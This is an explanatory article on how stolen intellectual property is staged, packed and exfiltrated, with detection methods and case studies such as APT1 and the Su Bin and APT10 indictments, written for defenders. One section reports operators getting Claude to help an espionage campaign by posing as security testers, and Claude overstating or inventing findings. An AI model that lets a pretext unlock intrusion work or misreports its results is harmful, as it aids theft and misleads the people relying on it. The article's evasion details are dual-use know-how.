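# How stolen intellectual property is staged and moved out of networks in bulk, and how to detect, limit and measure it

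## The steps of a bulk theft, the APT1 case and the arithmetic of transfer

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of a network. Intruders use it for extortion and fraud, and to steal intellectual property such as trade secrets, source code and engineering designs. They copy the files, so a company can have a decade of design work stolen with every original still in place. Intruders have to find the files, gather them and send them out of the network, which takes time and leaves records when the files amount to gigabytes or terabytes.

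A bulk theft has three steps. Collection means finding and copying files of interest from across the network. Staging means gathering the copies in one place inside the victim's network. Exfiltration means sending them out. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, intruders often compress and encrypt the data before sending it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against data exfiltration threats* (2023) instead divides the sequence into identifying, preparing, transferring and purging. In the purge, which is optional, intruders delete logs and leftover copies, making it harder to work out later what was taken.

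Intruders stage files in one place, rather than sending them out from wherever they found them, because this takes fewer connections to the outside server and so lowers the risk of detection (MITRE ATT&CK, *Data Staged*, 2017). The same entry describes staging as hard to prevent, because it relies on ordinary operating system functions, such as copying, that a company can't switch off. Signs of staging include files piling up in temporary or shared directories, followed soon afterwards by a compression program running. In a cloud environment, the intruder may create a new virtual machine and gather the data there. The signs are then a growing disk, or copies going into storage from a machine that shouldn't be making them.

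Egress is traffic leaving a network, and egress monitoring means recording and examining that traffic to detect exfiltration. Much of it relies on flow records, which log the two ends of a connection, its time and its byte count, but not its content. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, 2013) set out an internet standard for exporting such records. A byte count means little without a baseline, the normal level of outbound traffic for a machine, user or service. Sending 50 GB every night is normal for a backup server but worth investigating on a draughtsman's workstation. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery.

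### The APT1 intrusions

Mandiant's *APT1*, which the American security company published in February 2013, follows one group through all of these steps. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled intruders who stay in a network, and Mandiant assigned the number. The company traced the group to four large networks in Shanghai and concluded that it was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. China's Defence Ministry had said a month earlier that accusing the military without conclusive evidence was unprofessional and groundless. Since 2006, Mandiant had found the group inside 141 organisations in 20 industries, 115 of them in the United States. The group took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, pricing documents and executives' email.

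The intruders usually got in by emailing an attachment or link that installed a backdoor, software that lets an outsider send commands to the machine. The backdoor then connected out to a server that the intruders controlled. Mandiant explains that firewalls are good at stopping malware outside the network from connecting in, but less reliable at stopping malware already inside from connecting out. Bulk theft exploits the same weakness. The group then used stolen passwords to move from machine to machine, with techniques that system administrators also use, until it reached the files it wanted.

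The intruders packed those files with RAR, a common compression program, and password-protected the archives. Mandiant reports that many archives were still so large that the intruders had to split them before sending. One script it reproduces set each part at 200 MB and deleted itself when it finished. MITRE ATT&CK lists another possible motive for splitting, which is that fixed-size pieces may stay under the threshold at which a monitoring system raises an alert. Splitting leaves a series of files of identical size in a folder where nobody works, and later perhaps a run of near-identical byte counts in the flow records. The password keeps a content scanner from reading the archive but doesn't hide the archive's size.

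APT1 sent the parts out over FTP, an old and simple file-transfer protocol, or through the backdoors it already had. FTP is easy to recognise, and a large FTP transfer stands out in a company that rarely uses it. Backdoor traffic is harder to spot. APT1's backdoors typically used HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web pages, or a protocol the group had designed itself, and many added encryption. In flow records, a transfer through an HTTP backdoor looks like another web connection, unusual mainly because the office computer is sending data, whereas office computers mostly receive data from the web. A few of the samples Mandiant examined imitated the traffic of MSN Messenger, Jabber or Gmail's calendar.

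The group used two programs to steal email. An Outlook archive can hold years of messages, too many to send quickly and most of them of no interest, so the group wrote a program that extracted only the messages between two chosen dates. In one case Mandiant watched an intruder return once a week for four weeks to take only the past week's mail. The second program took messages straight from the mail server and needed a working username and password. A week of one person's email is a small file, so an alarm set on volume may well miss it. The better place to look is the mail server, where the intruder has logged in to an executive's account.

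The group sent most of this traffic to Shanghai through hop points, third parties' compromised machines that it used as relays, in some instances for years, without the owners' knowledge. (Later intruders have used managed meshes of relays, known as operational relay box or ORB networks.) The victim's flow records therefore showed a connection to an uninvolved company's server, quite possibly in the victim's own country, which is why Mandiant advised that blocking every Chinese address would not help. Visi Stark, the report's lead author, went further in an interview with the journalist Kim Zetter, *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China's PLA Hackers Came to Be*, saying that a victim of Chinese intruders at that time would never see a Chinese address connecting. According to the report, though, some of the domain names built into the backdoors had pointed to the group's home networks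 in Shanghai, so in some instances the intruders probably did communicate with victims directly.

### What Mandiant could measure

Mandiant gives several reasons why it often couldn't estimate how much the group had taken. The intruders deleted their archives after sending them, and normal business activity usually overwrote the remaining traces. Investigators often arrived so long after the theft that the traces were gone. Some victims preferred to spend their effort restoring security rather than finding out what they had lost. Victims' existing network monitoring also "rarely records or identifies the data theft".

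That remark about monitoring deserves some caution. Mandiant met these companies because intruders had got in and, in most cases, stayed. A company whose monitoring stopped a transfer on the first night had less reason to call in an outside investigator, so the caseload probably leans towards failures. The monitoring equipment also dates from 2013 or before. However, Mandiant found that in the vast majority of cases the group kept stealing for as long as it had access, and effective monitoring of outbound traffic ought to have cut some of those thefts short.

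Mandiant got a better view from the relays. Stark told Zetter that its staff would approach a company whose server the group had hijacked and offer to build a replacement if the company left the compromised machine running with Mandiant's monitoring on it. Staff then saw terabytes of RAR files pass through these machines. They often also had the commands used to create the archives, including the passwords, so they could open them and see what had been stolen. Sometimes they also had the keywords the intruders had searched for.

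The method was later disputed. David Sanger of *The New York Times* wrote in his 2018 book, *The Perfect Weapon*, that Mandiant's investigators had reached back into the hackers' own laptops and switched on the cameras. Federal Times' *controversial hack back debate undecided after new details* (2018) reported that FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, denied this and said Sanger had seen videos of "consensual security monitoring". According to SecurityWeek, FireEye described the videos as recordings of intruders at work on their command servers. That is at least consistent with the relay programme Stark describes. It also means that some of the best evidence of bulk theft in the APT1 case came from machines outside the victims' networks, beyond the reach of their egress monitoring.

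Mandiant calls the report's figures lower bounds because it believed it had seen only a small fraction of what APT1 did. The group kept its access to a victim's network for 356 days on average, and for 1,764 days, nearly five years, in the longest case. The average covers 91 of the 141 victims, because in the other cases the intruders were still active or Mandiant could not see when they had stopped. These figures measure the time from the first known activity to the last, so they are not strictly dwell times, which run from entry to discovery. The true stays were often longer, since early traces tend to vanish. The intruders were not active every day of a stay.

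The largest theft that Mandiant observed from a single organisation was 6.5 TB of compressed data over ten months. The total for all victims is much less certain. Mandiant states in its report's summary that the group stole hundreds of terabytes from at least 141 organisations, but in the chapter on data theft it says only that the group "likely" did, inferring this from the number of victims and the volume the group could evidently take from one of them. Even a total of 200 TB would mean an average loss of 1.4 TB across 141 victims.

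The group lost much of its infrastructure as a result of the report's publication. It abandoned some servers and tried to clean up others. A year later, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military hackers, one of whom the report had identified. Stark told Zetter that APT1 was mostly dissolved in a reorganisation, and that its people and tools moved to other units. He thinks Chinese intruders have since become more cautious and selective, though he acknowledges that others dispute any lasting effect.

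### How long a terabyte takes

Whether 6.5 TB is conspicuous depends on how fast it goes out. The formula is short:

time in seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits, since people measure files in bytes and connections in bits, and a byte has eight bits. Units here are decimal, so a megabyte (MB) is a million bytes, a terabyte (TB) is a million million bytes, and 1 Mbit/s is a million bits per second. One terabyte at 10 Mbit/s takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days.

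| Sustained rate | One 200 MB part | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 27 minutes | 93 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 9.3 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 16 seconds | 22 hours |

Real transfers take somewhat longer, because every packet carries addressing information along with the data and some packets need sending twice.

The same formula, solved for the rate, gives the average speed of APT1's largest known theft. 6.5 TB is 5.2 × 10¹³ bits, and ten months is about 26.3 million seconds, so the average was 1.98 Mbit/s. (If Mandiant counted in binary terabytes, which are a tenth larger, it was 2.2 Mbit/s.) That would have used about 2% of a 100 Mbit/s line, or 0.2% of a gigabit line. At that rate, about 21 GB left the network each day. If this victim's archives also left in 200 MB parts, that is 107 parts a day, or one every 13 or 14 minutes around the clock.

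This average doesn't show when the intruders sent the data. If they sent it only during eight hours of each night, the rate while sending would have been about 6 Mbit/s, and if they sent it on only one such night a week, about 42 Mbit/s. A 6 Mbit/s transfer is easy to miss in a large company's traffic, but one at 42 Mbit/s would take up two fifths of a 100 Mbit/s line until morning and might draw attention.

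Slow rates work only if the intruder has time, and dwell time varies widely. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the company's investigations during 2025, gives a median of 14 days across all cases and 122 days for cyber espionage. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, averaged 393 days. An intruder sending a steady 2 Mbit/s throughout would move out about 300 GB in 14 days, 2.6 TB in 122 days and 8.5 TB in 393 days. The weights of large AI models, the learned numbers that let someone run them, span roughly the same range of sizes.

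*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups settling on routers and remote-access gateways. These devices typically lack the detection software companies install on desktops and servers, which explains the long stays. Companies also commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover a 393-day intrusion, the records of its first nine or ten months may already be gone.

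In 52% of the 2025 cases the victim organisation found the first evidence, in 34% an outside party told it, and in the remaining 14% the intruders announced themselves. Extortionists normally do this, while spies have every reason to avoid it. Mandiant counts the first sign of any malicious activity, such as a malware alert or a strange login, and the data could be long gone by then. The percentages don't cover the harder question of when a transfer at a couple of megabits a second stands out from ordinary traffic, and who notices it.

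## What intruders select and what they take wholesale

An intruder who picks out the files that matter inside the victim's network has less to send out, but needs more activity on the file servers, the shared machines where a company keeps its documents. Copying everything within reach and sorting it after the transfer takes little searching, but the transfer is much larger. APT1 did some of each, taking terabytes of archives but selecting email by date.

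An intruder sorting files inside the network can choose by name with little effort, because a directory listing gives names, sizes and dates without opening any files. Choosing by content means opening every candidate, so the file server handles about as many reads as if the intruder had copied them all, although less data leaves the network.

### The C-17 file listings

Court papers from the American case against Su Bin describe a theft in which the conspirators chose files by name. Su, a Chinese citizen living in Canada who ran an aviation business, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two people in China, whom prosecutors identified as military officers, to steal military data from American companies between 2008 and 2014. One of the companies was Boeing, whose servers held files on the C-17, a military transport aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement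 for Defendant Su Bin*, one of the officers broke into the companies' computers and emailed Su lists of the files and folders he could reach. Su told him which to steal, and the officer then took them.

On 21 January 2010 the officer sent Su an archive of listings and asked which files were important, which were not, and what they were. On 25 January Su sent back a list with the useful entries marked in yellow. According to an FBI declaration attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), the archive held at least four listings, two of them about 321 and 1,381 pages long, and Su highlighted 146 files or folders in a 1,467-page document. At least 19 of those had "test" or "testing" in their names. (The declaration dates his reply to 26 January, perhaps because of time zones.) By 2 February the officer had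 sent 13 emails containing a total of eight C-17 listings.

Prosecutors argued that this selection spared the officer from downloading and examining files nobody needed. They had a reason to emphasize its importance, because they were answering Su's claim that he had played a minor part. But the emails support this argument, since the officer asked for guidance and got it.

How much the group took is less clear. Some of the 146 highlighted entries may have been folders holding any number of files, and the list was one of several, so the entries can't be used as a count of stolen files. The sentencing filing cites the officer's own claim of 85,000 stolen C-17 files. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* puts the theft from Boeing at more than 630,000 files. The Register (2014), quoting the criminal complaint, traces that larger number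 to the hackers as well, along with a total of 65 GB. AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) likewise attributes the 65 GB to emails the FBI obtained, and says it covers a two-year period. The sentencing filing doesn't reconcile 85,000 with 630,000. In at least one of its reports, the group asked for support to continue the work, which would have given it a reason to exaggerate.

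If the 630,000 files made up the 65 GB, the average file was about 100 kB, the size of a short document. Spread over two years, 65 GB is about 90 MB a day, less than half of one of APT1's 200 MB archive parts, so an alarm based on volume would have been unlikely to detect it. The file listings were smaller still, and even 1,467 pages of file names is only a few megabytes of text. That listing left the network before the files Su chose from it.

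When intruders select what they steal, the amount of data taken is also a poor guide to the harm. Prosecutors put the cost of writing just seven of the stolen C-17 technical orders, the Air Force's manuals for the aircraft, at between $1.5 million and $1.9 million. The group also obtained the flight test plan for the F-35 fighter, a single document that took nearly 60,000 hours of work.

### The 614 GB from a Navy contractor

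The theft of 614 GB from a US Navy contractor in 2018 looks more like wholesale copying. According to SecurityWeek, investigators told *The Washington Post* that a division of China's Ministry of State Security, working from Guangdong, carried out the breaches in January and February. The newspaper didn't name the contractor, which worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a research center for submarines and underwater weapons. The contractor kept the highly sensitive material on its unclassified network, according to Defense News (2018).

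The accounts differ a little on what the 614 GB contained. Defense News says all of it concerned Sea Dragon, a secretive project to develop an anti-ship missile for submarines. DW's *China hacked sensitive US Navy data* (2018) also lists signals and sensor data and information from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems. Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018) includes submarine communications data too. These articles all draw on the *Post*, which got the 614 GB figure from unnamed officials, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

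None of them explains how the hackers chose the files. The mixture of missile, sensor and radio material suggests that they copied a whole file store rather than working from a list, but a spy service interested in submarines might have picked exactly those subjects.

Spread evenly over the two months, 614 GB would be about 10 GB a day, or just under 1 Mbit/s. That is more than a hundred times the daily average in the Su case, but below APT1's average for its largest theft. The hackers may instead have sent it all in a few bursts. On a 100 Mbit/s line, the whole transfer would take less than 14 hours.

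Email provides firmer examples of wholesale copying. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, investigates criminals and spies who misuse it. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components, a method that takes routine messages along with designs. The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026) reports on hackers who stole email in Southeast Asia and gave outsiders access to it through a portal. This too is an inference, but such a portal makes most sense if the thieves take whole mailboxes and leave the searching to its users.

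### What language models change

Sorting used to take a long time because people had to do it. Someone who spent one minute on each of 630,000 files would need 10,500 hours, more than five years of full-time work. A language model, a program trained to read and write text, can do much of that reading in parallel and at any hour.

Easier sorting with AI models could make thefts smaller or larger. An intruder can use a model to select files more precisely and send out less. But a model also makes it worthwhile to steal a huge, disorderly collection that would once have gone unread, so the intruder has less need to select files before taking them.

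Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main account of a model sorting stolen data during an intrusion. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude against about 30 organisations, and a handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the attacks as defensive security testing. At one technology company, they directed it to query databases, extract data, identify proprietary information and categorise what it found by intelligence value. People approved the final choice of what to take. Anthropic gives an example of a database theft in which the model worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to 20 minutes.

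The order of events in the database example suggests that Claude sorted the data outside the victim's network, rather than doing Su's job inside it. The model first downloaded the complete results to a "local system", then sorted them, and a person then approved the exfiltration targets. Anthropic doesn't specify whose system that was. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, describes the group as running Claude from a machine set up for penetration testing. If the data went there, it had probably left the victim's network before it was sorted. In any case, Claude runs on servers outside the victim's network, so any text it reads has to leave that network first. A hosted model can therefore reduce the transfer by choosing from file names or samples, but not by reading everything. An intruder could avoid this by running a model on the victim's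 own machines, but that would mean installing gigabytes of software and keeping a processor conspicuously busy. Anthropic reports no instance of that in this campaign.

The sorting was also unreliable. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information, so the operators had to check its results. That was in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic doesn't say how much data the group took, so it's unclear from this case whether sorting reduced the amount stolen.

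The thefts in the company's 2026 cases were large. The Russian group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built, which suggests that at least some of the analysis followed the theft. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. Extortionists have less reason to be selective, since almost any private record gives them leverage. At an enterprise software company, the suspected affiliates began bulk theft within hours of gaining access. By contrast, Su had taken four days to answer an email about which files mattered, so a defender who noticed the listings would have had those days to act.

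Guru and colleagues come closest to a wider count. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 55.9% had used AI to collect data from local systems, a category in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Exfiltration made up only 2.8% of the 13,873 actions the researchers recorded. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because one counts accounts and the other counts actions. Writing a script that gathers files is also a different task from judging what the files are worth. The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch and anyone using another company's model.

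Anthropic observed models extracting, organising and ranking stolen data. It did not measure whether AI made the thefts larger or smaller. The 2026 cases seem to point to larger thefts, but Anthropic picked them because they were notable, and a small, selective theft is less likely to be noticed.

### What the file server records

Both patterns leave traces inside the network, where a defender can look before any data crosses the edge.

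| How the intruder chooses | On the file server | At the network edge | Decoy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | Mass directory listings, then reads of scattered files | A small list, then the chosen files | Work if the name appeals |
| By content | Reads of nearly every file | Chosen files, if the sorting happens inside | Almost certain to be opened |
| Takes everything | Reads of nearly every file | Everything | Almost certain to be copied |

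Listing a directory doesn't open any files, so a log of file reads alone will miss it. Common server systems can also record listings, but usually only after an administrator turns on auditing for the relevant folders. Staff create the same entries all day as they browse for documents, but an account that lists tens of thousands of folders in an hour stands out. Backup programs, virus scanners and search indexers do this too, so defenders need to know which accounts and machines run them, and should treat the same behaviour from anywhere else as suspicious.

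File-access alerts compare an account's reads with its baseline. They work best against wholesale copying, because hardly any engineer opens 100,000 files in a week. They are less useful against selective theft, because reading 146 files may be an ordinary day's work. More useful signs of selective theft are an account opening folders it has never used before, or returning to the same few folders at intervals. Chimera, a group that stole from chip makers, returned periodically, as APT1 did for email.

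A decoy file is a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, placed among real ones so that any access raises an alert. A single decoy in the right folder is enough to detect an intruder who copies everything, but it may miss one who chooses files by name. Suppose Su's 1,467 pages held 50 entries each, or about 73,000 in all. If he had highlighted his 146 at random and 100 decoys had been scattered through the list, there would have been about an 18% chance that he picked at least one. But he was looking for particular things, including test reports, so a decoy named like a test report would have had a much better chance than that. A model that opens every file to judge its contents will set off the decoys as surely as copying everything would.

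An alert from a decoy shows that an account opened a file. Intruders use stolen passwords, so the alert doesn't show who was using the account, what else they read, or whether anything left the network. Some decoy documents contact a server when opened, which can reveal that a copy got out, but only if the thief opens it on a connected machine with software that permits the contact. A lack of alerts proves little about whether data was stolen. An intruder who copies a backup, a database or a whole mailbox may never open the individual files on the file server, and the defender then has to rely on the records of the backup system, the database or the mail server.

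## Finding compressed, split and encrypted data before it leaves

After choosing files, intruders usually copy them to one place inside the network so that they need fewer connections to the outside. They then pack the copies into an archive, a single file that holds many others, as APT1 did with RAR. The packing program can compress, split and encrypt the data in one run, and each of these operations has a different effect on what a defender can see.

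Compression replaces repeats of a pattern with short references. Source code, logs and plain text are repetitive, so they often shrink to a quarter of their size or less. Photographs, video, and modern Word and Excel files hardly shrink because their formats are already compressed. Model weights also shrink far less than code, unless the thief accepts some loss of precision. A byte count at the network edge can therefore understate a theft, since 50 GB of outbound traffic might be 50 GB of video or 200 GB of code.

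Splitting an archive keeps each transfer small without changing the total amount sent. If a connection fails, the intruder resends one part instead of the whole archive. At 10 Mbit/s, a failure near the end of a 50 GB transfer would waste about 11 hours, compared with less than three minutes for a 200 MB part. The parts won't trigger an alert on the size of a single transfer, but together they may trigger one on a machine's daily total.

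Encryption hides a file's contents, as with APT1's password-protected archives, but a company can still see the file's location, its size and the program that made it. An investigator who later recovers the archive needs the password to open it. People often type the password into the command that creates the archive, so a company that logs full commands may have a copy.

### How widespread packing is

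MITRE's catalogue entry *Archive Collected Data* (2020, last updated May 2026) lists more than 80 examples of attackers packing data with ordinary tools, including about 40 named groups. About half of the examples mention RAR or WinRAR. The list includes both spies and ransomware gangs. The Russian group APT29 packed stolen email into password-protected archives during the SolarWinds intrusions, and the Chinese group Volt Typhoon split a stolen password database into several encrypted parts. Other groups used packing tools that come with Windows or Linux, so a search for unauthorised programs would have missed them.

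Three of the groups in MITRE ATT&CK's entry on local staging have kept the results in the recycle bin rather than a temporary folder.

These entries come from published reports, so they show that many known groups pack their data, but not how often intrusions involve packing. Kutscher's breakdown of Mandiant's 2025 cases comes closer to measuring frequency. Investigators found staging in 39.6% of cases, archiving in 11.4% and sending data in pieces of limited size in 0.2%. The percentages rise in steps of about 0.24 points, which suggests that there were about 410 cases and that only one involved size-limited sending. All three figures are probably too low, because intruders delete archives and investigators can count only what they find. Some of the intruders also stole nothing, so the figures don't give the share of thefts that involved staging.

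Archiving also seems to be more common in more serious intrusions. Among the accounts Anthropic banned, Guru and colleagues found archiving three to five times more common in the highest-risk group than overall.

### Two indictments

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2018) charges Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong as members of APT10, a group that prosecutors link to the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. From about 2006, the group allegedly stole hundreds of gigabytes from technology companies and American government agencies, sending the files out in encrypted archives. From about 2014, it also broke into managed service providers, which run other companies' computers, and used the providers' access to reach their clients. It often moved a client's packed files to a machine belonging to the provider or another client before sending them out.

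This detour would make the theft harder to recognise. The client that owned the files would see a transfer to its service provider, which has good reason to connect to its machines, or to another machine the provider manages. If the archive then left through a different client's network, that client would see outbound traffic containing another client's files. The provider was best placed to connect the two transfers. The group usually deleted the stolen files from the compromised machines afterwards, which prosecutors say prevented anyone from identifying exactly what it had taken.

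The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* announces the case against Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, former classmates accused of stealing terabytes of data over more than ten years. Prosecutors allege that they worked partly for the ministry and partly for their own profit.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), the two men typically packed data into encrypted RAR files and frequently changed the file extension to ".jpg" so the archives looked like pictures. They often worked in the recycle bin, which Windows hides by default. In March 2019 Li allegedly used a real user's account at a medical device company to create a folder inside the recycle bin, then built archives there. At two other companies he changed the timestamps on files, which can mislead an investigator who searches by date.

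Anyone who checks the file size can spot a large archive disguised as a picture. In March 2020, Li allegedly looked through 40 RAR files with ".jpg" names in an images folder on a Spanish defence firm's webmail server. Prosecutors say he stole about 900 GB from the firm. If the 40 files held all of it, they averaged more than 22 GB each, thousands of times the size of an ordinary photograph.

Choosing a web server probably helped him too, because web servers send files to outside visitors all day, so an archive download is less conspicuous there than on an office computer. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on remote staging lists several other groups that moved stolen data to internet-facing servers before collecting it. A company can counter this by keeping a record of what belongs in its web folders and checking for additions.

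### A worked example with 200 GB

Prosecutors say one of the thefts, from a Californian technology and defence firm, amounted to 200 GB. They say Li compressed the firm's files into RAR archives, split the archives into smaller files and then removed the original archives. The indictment doesn't specify whether the 200 GB is the size before or after compression.

Suppose an intruder compresses 200 GB of source code and documents and splits the archive into 200 MB parts. The archive's size is 200 GB divided by the compression ratio. The ratios in the table are assumptions, 4:1 for a collection that is mostly code and plain text and 1.25:1 for one that is mostly PDFs and Office files.

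| | 4:1 | 1.25:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Archive size | 50 GB | 160 GB |
| Number of 200 MB parts | 250 | 800 |
| Sending time at 10 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 36 hours |
| Extra disk space at the peak | 300 GB | 520 GB |

The last row assumes the intruder copies the files to one disk, builds a complete archive there and then splits it, so the copies, the archive and the parts all exist at once. A program that writes the parts directly would need 250 GB or 360 GB.

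In a mixed collection, the files that compress poorly make up most of the archive. If half of the 200 GB compresses at 4:1 and half at 1.25:1, the archive is 25 + 80 = 105 GB, or 525 parts.

### Checking machines and internal traffic

Archive programs running where they don't belong are a good place to start. MITRE's *Detect Archiving and Encryption of Collected Data (T1560)* (2025) describes checking which program started a compression program and whether a large archive appeared soon afterwards. An engineer might well start WinRAR from the desktop, but a browser or web server is much less likely to start it. Li and Dong usually controlled machines through web shells, which are small programs planted on a server to run an outsider's commands. When files are packed through a web shell, the web server can appear to have started the archive program.

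Backups and software builds run archive programs all the time, but predictably, with the same account packing the same folders on the same machine at a set hour or after a code change. A company can list these combinations as permitted and review all other archiving. Permitting a program by name alone is too loose, because an intruder can run the same program from another account.

Large new files with high entropy are another sign. Entropy measures how unpredictable a file's bytes are, from 0 bits per byte when every byte is the same to 8 when they look random. Plain text usually scores between 4 and 5, while encrypted and well-compressed files come close to 8. Entropy is therefore better at separating these files from other files than at telling encrypted archives from ordinary compressed ones, although MITRE suggests a threshold for doing that.

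A RAR archive renamed as a JPEG is hard to detect by entropy, because real JPEGs are also compressed and have roughly the same entropy. Its first few bytes identify it, because RAR and JPEG files each begin with their own fixed marker. There are few innocent reasons to give an archive a picture's file name.

Encrypted backups and finished software packages are also large and have high entropy. Backup software normally catalogues what it writes, and build systems log their packages, so a defender can look up an unfamiliar file in those records. If the file appears in neither, the defender can then check which account created it and when. A log entry made when the file was created and stored on another machine is more reliable than the file's own timestamp.

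A sudden loss of disk space is a cruder sign, but it exposed a long-running theft at InfoTrax Systems, a Utah company that runs ordering systems for direct sellers. According to the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, an intruder accessed the company's data 17 times over almost two years without the company noticing. On 7 March 2016, InfoTrax received an alert that a server had run out of space, because the intruder had built an archive so big that it filled the disk. The stolen data was personal, but an archive of designs would have taken up space in the same way. The intruder kept taking data for a few more weeks after the alert.

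InfoTrax discovered the intrusion because the disk happened to be too small for the intruder's archive. A 50 GB archive takes up half the free space on a disk with 100 GB free, but only 0.5% of a 10 TB disk, so an alert for an unusually fast drop in free space is more useful than one that waits until the disk is full. Backups and software builds can also use hundreds of gigabytes overnight, so the defender has to find the largest new files and check which program and account wrote them. Theft is still possible if the space is free again by morning, because intruders delete their archives and builds delete their temporary files.

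Heavy copying to one machine shows up in flow records if the company collects them inside its network as well as at the edge. MITRE's *Detection of Remote Data Staging Prior to Exfiltration* (2025) describes comparing such transfers with a volume threshold and a list of machines that normally send files. Copying 200 GB over an internal network running at one gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes, so a report read the next day may come too late to stop the data from leaving.

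Backup servers collect data from many machines every night, and build servers fetch large amounts of source code. Both have a history of doing so from much the same machines. A desktop computer that suddenly starts receiving files from 20 servers has no such history, though it may be part of a planned migration, which the IT department can confirm. Comparing a machine's incoming transfers with its history won't help if the intruder packs the files on the server where they were already stored.

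Each of these signs produces false alarms, so it makes sense to combine them. MITRE's *Detection of Local Data Staging Prior to Exfiltration* (2025) describes a rule that looks for an account reading files from many folders and then writing to a single staging folder, often in compressed form, within a limited time. The company chooses the folders and the time limit. A build server may do the same with every build, so the rule should work better on file servers and desktops. MITRE gives no error rates for any of these rules, so each company has to measure false alarms on its own network.

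### When there is time to intervene

Staging may be the best moment to detect a bulk theft, because the data is still on machines that the defender controls. Disconnecting the staging machine stops any remaining data from leaving. The defender may also recover the archive before the intruder deletes it and, with the password, see what the intruder selected. In the worked example, even an alert on the first outgoing part would leave most of the 11 or 36 hours to act. But on a gigabit connection the 50 GB archive could leave in under seven minutes, so the alert would have to come while the intruder was still copying or packing.

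All of this depends on the intruder staging the data on a machine that the company monitors, rather than on a router or in another company's network.

Some intruders skip staging. A backdoor can compress a file as it sends it out, without ever writing an archive to disk. An intruder with access to an organisation's cloud data can also take it directly from the provider, without building an archive on the organisation's own machines. Kutscher describes a group called UNC6040 that telephoned employees and persuaded them to authorise a version of a legitimate cloud application that the group controlled. The application gave the group access to the organisations' data.

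Model weights also suit direct transfer because they are already stored together in a few large files. If an intruder sends data straight out, the defender has to rely on outbound traffic and on file server or cloud provider records of who read the data.

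## Data leaving through cloud storage, web services and code hosts

APT1 sent its archives to servers that it ran or had hijacked. Other intruders open an account with a commercial storage service, such as OneDrive, Dropbox or Google Drive, and upload the files there. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) lists 44 groups, campaigns and programs that have done this or can, and 16 of the entries mention Dropbox.

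A company can't easily judge such an upload from its network traffic, because its own staff may use the same service all day. The connection goes to a Microsoft or Google server, so a list of malicious addresses doesn't help. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, hides both the file and the account that receives it. The company can still see which machine sent the data, when, how many bytes it sent and usually the name of the service. But an employee's work account and an intruder's account can have the same service name and server address. Decrypting the traffic at the company gateway (TLS inspection) can tell the two accounts apart, though the contents of a password-protected archive stay unreadable.

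The byte count is useful only if the company tracks it for each user or machine. Suppose 5,000 employees each upload 200 MB a day to a storage service, or 1 TB in all. A stolen 20 GB archive would add only 2% to that total, which nobody would notice, but it is 100 times what one employee normally uploads in a day, so an individual baseline would flag it. The baseline would also flag an employee moving an old project folder to the cloud, so someone has to find out which of the two happened.

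### Chimera in Taiwan and at NXP

Chimera is a suspected Chinese group that stole from chip makers and airlines. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, described the thefts in Taiwan in its *Chimera APT Threat Report*. During 2018 and 2019, CyCraft examined more than 30,000 computers at chip companies and found several intrusions in the Hsinchu science park, two of which it analysed in detail.

One victim already subscribed to CyCraft's monitoring service. CyCraft dates that intrusion to 9 and 10 December 2019, by which time the intruders had compromised 15 machines and six accounts. The other victim called CyCraft in after noticing suspicious activity during a network upgrade. That intrusion had lasted more than 13 months, from 7 October 2018 to 18 November 2019, and had reached 24 machines and eight accounts. Judging by the file names, the intruders took chip documents, software development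 kits and source code.

At both companies, the intruders packed files with the same copy of RAR, a 2006 version with one byte altered. They gave it harmless names, including that of a Java updater. CyCraft couldn't explain the altered byte, but the change gave the program a new fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents. A search for the genuine RAR's fingerprint would therefore miss this copy, though investigators could search for the new fingerprint elsewhere. Checks on archiving behaviour don't depend on the program's name or fingerprint.

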